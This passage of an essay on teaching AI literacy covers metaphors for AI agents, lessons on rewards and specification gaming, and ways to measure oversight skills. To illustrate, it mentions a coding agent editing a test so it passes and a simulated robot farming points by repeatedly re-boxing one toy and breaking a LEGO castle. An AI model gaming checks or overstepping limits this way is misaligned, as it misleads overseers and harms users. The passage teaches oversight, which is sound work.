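The bigger problem with describing AI as a role-player is that "only playing" sounds harmless. Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account will take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was playing a role. An agent's emails and payments are real too. A role-player also doesn't seem like something anyone could be responsible for, so a teacher would have to add who wrote the part and who let the actor use the bank account.

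### Goal-directed machine

It is also possible to describe agents without comparing them to anything. The teacher keeps what "AI is a tool" gets right about responsibility, keeps a modest version of what it implies about the mind, and drops the claim about behavior. The result might be:

> An AI agent is a machine that works toward a goal. It chooses its own steps, so it may do things nobody asked for. It can do this without feeling anything. The people who build and use it are responsible for what it does.

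The idea of a machine with a purpose is older than AI. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that scientists could study purpose as a kind of behavior. A torpedo that follows its target has a purpose in their sense because it uses the signals it receives to correct its course, and nobody needs to suppose that it wants to hit the ship. With Dennett's intentional stance, people could later describe far more complicated systems in much the same way.

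This description makes only modest claims about the mind. "It doesn't need to feel anything" is safer than "it has no feelings" because philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could feel, and a child can use an agent safely without settling that question. The description also mentions that an agent may take steps nobody requested, which is the fact most relevant to oversight.

The main problem with describing an AI agent as "a machine that works toward a goal" is that it gives people very little to picture. Someone who has worked with an employee or trained a dog has hundreds of memories to help them work out what might go wrong. This description brings back almost none, so people may remember it without being able to use it.

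The word "goal" can also mislead, because a pupil will probably take it to mean whatever the user typed. The user's words, the rewards used in training and the company's instructions all affect what an agent does, and they can conflict. For example, a programmer may want a working program, but the coding agent edits a test so that it passes, perhaps because training rewarded passing tests. A teacher would need at least one such example to show that an agent's goal may not be quite what its user had in mind.

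### Agency without feelings

This plain description works only if people can think of something as acting toward a goal without also thinking it has feelings. Adults routinely think of companies this way. In experiments from 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people thought it natural to say a corporation intends to release a product but odd to say it is feeling upset.

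Adults also do it to some extent with AI. In another experiment by Harris-Watson and colleagues, 485 students read about either a human or an AI joining their team. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI scored 4.52 for agency and the human 5.87. The gap was larger for experience, where the AI scored 2.65 and the human 5.91.

Calling the AI a "teammate" instead of a "support" may have slightly raised its perceived agency, from 4.35 to 4.68, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The label had no reliable effect on perceived experience, meaning the capacity to feel. In the experiment that compared "teammate" with "tool", however, "teammate" raised both. Words for a close relationship therefore seem to lead people to attribute feelings as well as agency to AI, while milder words may not.

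People also fill in what they aren't told, as they did with Corion, so a lesson on agents should mention feelings explicitly. It should probably also avoid verbs like "wants", because participants in the video experiments tended to group intentions with emotions. "It works toward a refund" may be safer than "it wants a refund".

Children will need more help telling agency from feelings. They rated a robot almost as highly for feelings as for agency, and nobody has tested whether one sentence from a teacher would teach a six-year-old the difference.

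### One description or several

The table compares the descriptions on the four questions. The answers are judgments, and a good teacher could improve many of them with a sentence of explanation.

| Description | Helps people predict what agents do | Avoids suggesting feelings | Keeps people responsible | A child can understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Poorly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee | Well, except for odd errors and copies | No | Partly | Partly |
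| Delegate | Well, with the same exceptions | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Teammate | Partly, but suggests shared aims | No | Partly | Yes |
| Animal | Partly, especially how rewards go wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Institution | Partly, especially errors in rare cases | Yes | Partly | No |
| Normal technology | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Role-player | Partly, especially what agents say about themselves | Mostly | Poorly | Partly |
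| Goal-directed machine | Well, but gives little to picture | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Some failures are easier to repair than others, so the descriptions shouldn't be ranked by counting the "yes" entries in each row. A teacher can add "it doesn't need to feel anything" or "you are still responsible" in a few seconds, and the experiments with Corion suggest that adults, at least, take in the point about feelings. Teaching someone to imagine forty steps that an agent might take is much slower. The choice of description should therefore depend most on how well it helps people predict what an agent will do. By that standard, "delegate" and "goal-directed machine" are the best single choices, and a teacher can easily combine them by describing a machine that acts on someone's behalf.

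But people could also learn several descriptions. The water picture and the crowd picture of electric circuits each helped with different problems, so neither was the right one to teach alone. In 1989 the psychologist Rand Spiro and colleagues warned that medical students often keep the errors that come with a single good analogy. They recommended combining several analogies for muscle fibers, including a rowing crew and a turnbuckle, so that each corrects what another gets wrong.

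For an AI agent, different descriptions suit different moments.

| When someone is... | A useful description | The question it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to hand over a task | Delegate | What could it do without my seeing? |
| Writing the goal | Animal in training | How could it get the reward without doing what I meant? |
| Granting access | Normal technology | What is the least it needs, and can I undo what it does? |
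| Checking the result | Bureaucracy | What is unusual about my case? |
| Reading its explanation or apology | Role-player | Is this what happened, or only what a helpful assistant would say? |
| Working out who should put things right | Tool | Who built it, and who let it act? |

The man with the bills didn't ask himself any of these questions. If he had asked just "What is unusual about my case?", he might have thought of his mother.

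One objection is that this asks too much of teachers and pupils. Teachers have little time for AI, and many are still learning about it themselves. Pupils might mix up the descriptions, just as the people Norman watched confused similar devices. People could also pick whichever of the six descriptions is most convenient. A user might treat the agent as a trusted teammate when handing over work, and a company might call it a tool to sound reassuring. Spiro's medical students, unlike these pupils, were adults who spent years on their subject.

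The objection is a good reason not to teach all six at once, but it doesn't show that people can manage only one. Everyone could learn the plain description of a machine that works toward a goal, along with one comparison and an explanation of where that comparison fails. Older students could add others as they use agents for more kinds of work. A class of seven-year-olds could begin with the dolphin and the sheet of paper, as long as someone tells them that the dolphin enjoys the fish but the machine doesn't need to enjoy anything.

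## Teaching and testing the ability to oversee agents

A teacher can explain in a minute that an agent is a machine that works toward a goal on someone's behalf, but supervising one is a skill that pupils would have to practice. A course could follow the six oversight tasks, from stating a goal and its limits to undoing harm. Pupils would need a practice account where mistakes do no harm, and some of the practice jobs would need to go wrong.

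No published trial appears to have taught all this to school pupils and then measured how well they supervised an agent. But researchers have tried teaching one useful part, how a machine learns to pursue a reward. A pupil who understands rewards might be able to guess why a coding agent might edit a test instead of fixing the program.

### Lessons on rewards

In *ARtonomous* (Dietz, Tarrow and colleagues, 2022), 15 pupils aged 11 to 14 trained a simulated school bus on a tablet. Each pupil watched a five-minute animation about reinforcement learning, which began with how to train a dog. They then tested the bus on its route, worked out where it went wrong and chose a practice track, such as one with tight turns, to fix the problem. They did this three times and then wrote code to make the bus stop for passengers. The session took 90 minutes.

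Most of the pupils couldn't say what machine learning was at the start. At the end, 14 of the 15 described reinforcement learning as learning from rewards, penalties or experience. They also judged whether eight robotics problems would be better solved by reinforcement learning or by ordinary code, and got 85% right on average. The study had no comparison group, though, and all the pupils had already done some programming and robotics.

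The pupils chose what the bus practiced on, but the researchers had set the rewards. The pupils therefore saw a machine fail to reach a goal but never saw one reach the wrong goal. Asked for another example of reinforcement learning, a 13-year-old described a pupil who does his homework because the teacher punished him for skipping it the day before. That is a fair account of how penalties work, but it leaves out that a pupil could also avoid punishment by copying a friend's homework. Another pupil wanted to ask the maker of a self-driving car why it had a steering wheel if it drove itself, and a lesson on oversight could start from that question.

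Other trials have had similar results. *TrainYourSnakeAI* (Hinojosa, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) let 71 middle school pupils set some of the values that control how a program learns to play the video game Snake. Of the 50 who hadn't known about reinforcement learning, 30 could describe it adequately afterwards. *Balancing Act* (Burman, Coney and colleagues, 2025) taught pupils aged 13 to 16 using a LEGO car and a simulated beam that has to balance a ball. According to the paper, the pupils' reflections afterwards showed that they understood the basic ideas.

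*Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026) has pupils take the role of the machine. Two players each steer a cup of hot chocolate around a platform game and collect marshmallows, but nobody explains the scoring. They find out by trial and error that each player gets more points for one color of marshmallow than for the other, and that every move loses a point. They also share a score, so racing each other to the finish doesn't help.

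The researchers tried the game at an Austrian school with pupils aged 11 and 12. They compared 38 who had played it with 64 who had spent the session on other computing activities. The players' ratings of how well they knew the terms "reward function", "reinforcement learning" and "agent" (in the computer science sense) rose significantly more than the other pupils' ratings. But the researchers didn't test whether the pupils knew what the terms meant.

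The players' answers also shifted on whether an AI must understand a task to solve it. Vielsack and colleagues concluded that teachers should talk more about how AI differs from people. Pupils who play the part of an AI bring their own understanding to the game, so they may need a reminder that a machine can collect points without understanding anything.

These trials suggest that many 11-year-olds can learn how rewards work in an hour or two. The results mostly cover whether pupils can explain rewards, but someone overseeing an agent has to foresee how it might earn a reward in the wrong way.

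Some university students have practiced finding and closing loopholes in a robot's reward by playing a game. In *AI Alignment*, Mediavilla Southwood, Pons Echevarria and colleagues, who were studying data science and philosophy, describe running it with other students. One team plays a dishwashing robot and the other plays its developers. The robot team looks for a way to earn the reward without doing the job properly. The developers then rewrite the reward to rule that out, and the robot team tries again.

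Six groups of data science students played a game in which they looked for loopholes that a dishwashing robot could exploit. They came up with few distinct ideas, and most involved hiding the dirt from the robot's sensors by stacking the dirty plates, turning them over or painting over the dirt. A robot rewarded for each dish it cleaned could also make more dishes dirty, but the students found loopholes that didn't involve hiding the dirt harder to imagine. If data science students struggle with this, ordinary users can't be expected to list everything an agent might do wrong, which is another argument for general limits.

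*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a university course that starts with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. Students then write about specification gaming, the limits of human oversight, and whether an agent that perfectly fulfills its goal can be evil or whether its designers are responsible. In the second week, they have to guide an AI to decode a Morse message that has no gaps between the letters, without writing any code. They hand in a log of everything they and the AI wrote, so a teacher can see when each student noticed that the AI had gone wrong, which the answer alone wouldn't show.

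### A lesson about a goal that backfires

A teacher could combine these ideas in a lesson for pupils aged about 11 to 13. The version below, which nobody has tested, needs a simple simulation of a robot in a bedroom with four toys on the floor. Some existing materials are similar. Science Buddies has a project in which students change the rewards and punishments for a simulated agent in a maze. In Day of AI's *How Do Machines Learn? (with Coding)*, students add a learning agent to a game they have built.

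1. **Predict.** Pupils write down what they want the robot to do, and anything it might do that they wouldn't want.
2. **Write the goal.** The class turns its goal into points. A likely first attempt is 5 points each time a toy goes into the toy box, minus 1 point for every move so that the robot doesn't waste time. The robot can make up to 60 moves.
3. **Hear the report.** Pupils work out that tidying all four toys takes 12 moves, which would score 4 × 5 − 12 = 8 points. The teacher runs the simulation with the screen hidden and announces that the robot has scored 86.
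4. **Look at the room.** Three toys are still on the floor. The robot put one toy in the box, which took three moves, and then took it out and put it back 28 times. Each repeat took two moves and earned 5 points, a gain of 3, so the total was (5 − 3) + 28 × 3 = 86.
5. **Repair it.** Pupils can change what earns points, by counting only the toys that are in the box at the end. Or they can change the room, by fitting a lid that lets toys in but not out.
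6. **Run it again.** The robot now puts away all four toys, but it drives through a half-built LEGO castle because going around would cost two more moves. Pupils can take off points for breaking the castle, but next time there might be a jigsaw puzzle in the way. Someone may then suggest a general limit, such as touching nothing except the four toys without asking.
7. **Try an errand.** Pupils write a goal and some limits for an agent with access to a practice inbox, and list what they would check afterwards.

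*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides specification gaming into two overlapping kinds, which match the two repairs in step 5. In one kind, the reward is flawed, and in the other, the reward may be reasonable but the system's surroundings allow an unintended shortcut. Limiting an agent's access to a bank account repairs the surroundings, and people can often do it without foreseeing exactly what the agent would have done with the account.

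The simulation doesn't show that an email agent usually works without counting points. Its developers used rewards during training, and the habits it acquired then can show up in later jobs. A teacher would have to explain this, or pupils might think the agent keeps score while it handles email.

Pupils also might not connect a robot and some toys with an agent and some emails. A teacher could find out by giving the class a similar errand a month later without mentioning the robot. If most pupils checked only the agent's report, the lesson would have taught them little about overseeing agents.

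### AI management and Agentivism

In *What AI Management Skills Should K-12 Students Learn?* (November 2026), Ross proposed that schools teach pupils to manage AI. Ross, a former senior director at an organization that trains teachers in project-based learning, lists four skills: defining goals, setting guardrails, establishing quality standards, and reviewing and revising the results. Pupils would practice on a chatbot before managing agents. Teachers would assess whether pupils understood the work they handed in, partly by asking follow-up questions.

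The four skills cover several of the oversight tasks, and teachers could start teaching them now with software they already have. But a chatbot stops after every answer, so pupils would get little practice in interrupting it or undoing its actions. Pupils might also set guardrails without finding out whether the guardrails worked, since a chatbot that can only write has few chances to break them.

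Ross doesn't report a trial of the proposal, which draws on a course run by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. Executive MBA students in the course used AI tools and agents to develop startup ideas and build prototypes. Mollick argues that they directed AI well because of their management experience and subject knowledge. If he is right, the result is mixed for schools, because 11-year-olds have much less of both.

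A second proposal, from April 2026, is a theory of learning. Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, start from the problem that a pupil who uses AI can hand in good work without having learned anything. They define learning as a lasting growth in what a person can do, and say that with AI it happens in four linked ways:

- **Delegation:** the learner hands over parts of the task but still frames the problem and sets the criteria.
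- **Checking:** the learner compares what the AI produced with evidence and with the requirements of the task.
- **Reconstruction:** the learner reworks the result until they can explain it and say when it would fail.
- **Transfer:** later, the learner can do something similar with less help from AI.

The theory has some indirect support. Yan and Gašević cite research in which students wrote better essays with AI but gained no more knowledge than others, and a study in which people relied on AI less when they had to justify accepting its advice. They also derive six predictions from the theory. One is that people who often delegate without reworking the results will become worse at judging their own competence. The predictions fit some existing findings, but *Agentivism* is a conceptual paper, and nobody has yet shown that a course based on the theory works better than other courses.

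The theory is also about learning while using AI, which isn't quite the same as overseeing it. A pupil who can write a good essay alone has learned to write, but may still not know what an agent did in her email. Yan and Gašević mostly describe people checking AI's explanations, drafts and suggestions, and seldom its actions.

Still, the theory suggests that pupils may need to learn how to do a job themselves before they can supervise an agent that does it, which a course on agents could easily neglect. In the Python experiment, people's programming skill seemed to matter more than their experience with agents, though the same may not be true of other work.

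### How researchers measure AI literacy

Researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves, testing what they know or watching them do something. A 2024 review by Tomáš Lintner found 16 AI literacy scales that researchers had tried to validate. Thirteen were self-ratings, and only three tested what people knew or could do. Nobody had checked whether any of the 16 worked equally well across cultures.

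The table shows how each kind of measure could cover agents. The questions are illustrations and don't come from any existing test.

| Kind of measure | A question about AI in general | A question about overseeing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well could you explain machine learning to a friend? | How confident are you that you could stop an agent before it did harm? |
| Knowledge test | Which of these systems learns from data? | An agent may read and send email. Which of these things could it do without asking you? |
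| Performance task | Use a chatbot to answer this question, and correct its mistakes. | Supervise this agent for 20 minutes, then find and undo anything it did that you didn't want. |

Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they barely correlated with test scores in the three studies that Verí combined. Knowledge tests are better. In 2024 Yueqiao Jin and colleagues published a 20-question multiple-choice test about generative AI, and its scores predicted students' performance on a chatbot task better than their self-ratings did. But someone who knows that an agent can send email may still not check the sent folder, so a test of oversight should include a performance task. Verí found no validated test of this kind for individuals.

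Such a task would be tricky to score. Someone who blocks every action will prevent all harm, but the agent will get nothing done. One solution is to mix harmful and harmless actions and calculate

score = *H* − *F*

where *H* is the share of harmful actions a person stops and *F* is the share of harmless ones. Suppose an agent attempts ten of each. A pupil who stops everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a pupil who stops nothing. One who stops seven harmful actions and two harmless ones scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The formula treats all harms as equal, so a real test would have to give more weight to an action like cancelling an alarm pendant than to one like saving an unwanted file.

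In 2029 the OECD plans to give 15-year-olds in many countries a performance test of AI literacy as part of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). Each round of PISA adds an extra subject to reading, mathematics and science, and in 2029 it will be Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy. Pupils will work in a simulated environment with versions of the internet, social media and generative AI tools. The OECD wants to know whether they can judge how credible content is, understand how digital and AI tools work and what role people play in them, and use such tools responsibly to communicate and create.

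None of those tools is an agent with access to a pupil's accounts. But the format would suit an agent well, because the test's designers already have to build the kind of realistic setting an agent would act in. A scripted agent could make the same mistakes for every pupil, as in the proposed experiment comparing framings. Governments also follow PISA results closely, so a task on agents could give schools a stronger reason to teach oversight than a voluntary framework does.

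### Does more literacy mean better oversight?

It seems obvious that people who know more about AI will use it more carefully, but two sets of findings complicate this.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. The pattern appeared in data comparing countries and in six further studies. These people were more likely to find AI magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. They didn't have a higher opinion of its abilities or ethics than people who knew more.

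This is partly good news for AI education, since people who find an agent less magical may think harder before they delegate to it. But for tasks that people don't associate with human qualities, such as analyzing test results, those who knew more about AI were keener to use it. Finding a cheaper energy plan is probably closer to analyzing test results than to writing a poem, so a course might make pupils more willing to delegate such errands. Whether that is a problem depends on how well they then supervise the agent, which Tully and colleagues didn't study.

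The other finding is that people who worked with AI overestimated how well they did. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, and those with more technical knowledge of AI were also more confident. A second study with 452 people had similar results. Overconfidence matters for oversight because someone who is sure a job went well has little reason to check it.

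However, Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated themselves. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their answers to logic problems, in which case the results reflect confidence more than knowledge. The researchers also didn't teach the participants anything, so the results can't show that an AI course makes people overconfident. A course could guard against overconfidence by having pupils estimate how many of an agent's mistakes they have caught, and then showing them the full list.

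### Training adults

Most adults left school before anyone taught AI literacy, so their training is largely up to employers. From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organizations that supply or use AI systems to do what they could to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating the systems for them, but it didn't say what level was sufficient.

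The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed this duty on July 27, 2026. Organizations now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. According to the regulation, the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organization and particularly burdened smaller companies. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary from a German learning platform, explains that employers don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of AI literacy.

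The regulation also tells the European Commission and national governments to help employers with training and information. It says they could draw on existing frameworks, including the AILit Framework, which was written for schools. If they do, workplace training could have the same gaps in what it teaches about agents.

There is little evidence that workplace training works. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a brief for the think tank interface, found no published evidence that any course run by a company or public body meets the Article 4 requirement. They suggest three reasons. Companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law is about how systems fail and cause harm. Nobody sets a minimum standard for courses, and there is no validated way to measure whether staff have learned what they need.

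A lack of published evidence doesn't mean all the training fails, since few employers have reason to publish an evaluation. The finding also referred to the stricter duty that applied before the July change. Interface's web version of the brief (2026), which reflects that change, omits the finding and instead calls for validated ways to assess training. Under the new wording, an employer may be able to comply by offering a suitable course, even if it doesn't improve anyone's oversight.

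Governments are expanding training anyway. The United Kingdom aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, and people who complete approved short courses earn a digital badge to show employers. Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates in the EU until a good test exists, because without one a certificate might show only that someone had finished a course.

In the meantime, they propose three levels of training. Everyone in an organization would learn what AI is and what its general risks are. People who use AI in their jobs would also learn how their particular systems fail, how to verify outputs, and when to refer a problem to someone else. People who operate or oversee high-risk systems would learn how to monitor them, how to recognize malfunctions, and when and how to intervene.

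This is a sensible way to avoid giving everyone the same course, but it fits agents imperfectly. An office worker whose agent answers customers and pays invoices would probably be in the middle group, because the AI Act is unlikely to class the agent as high-risk. She would learn to verify what it writes, but only the top group would be trained to monitor it and step in.
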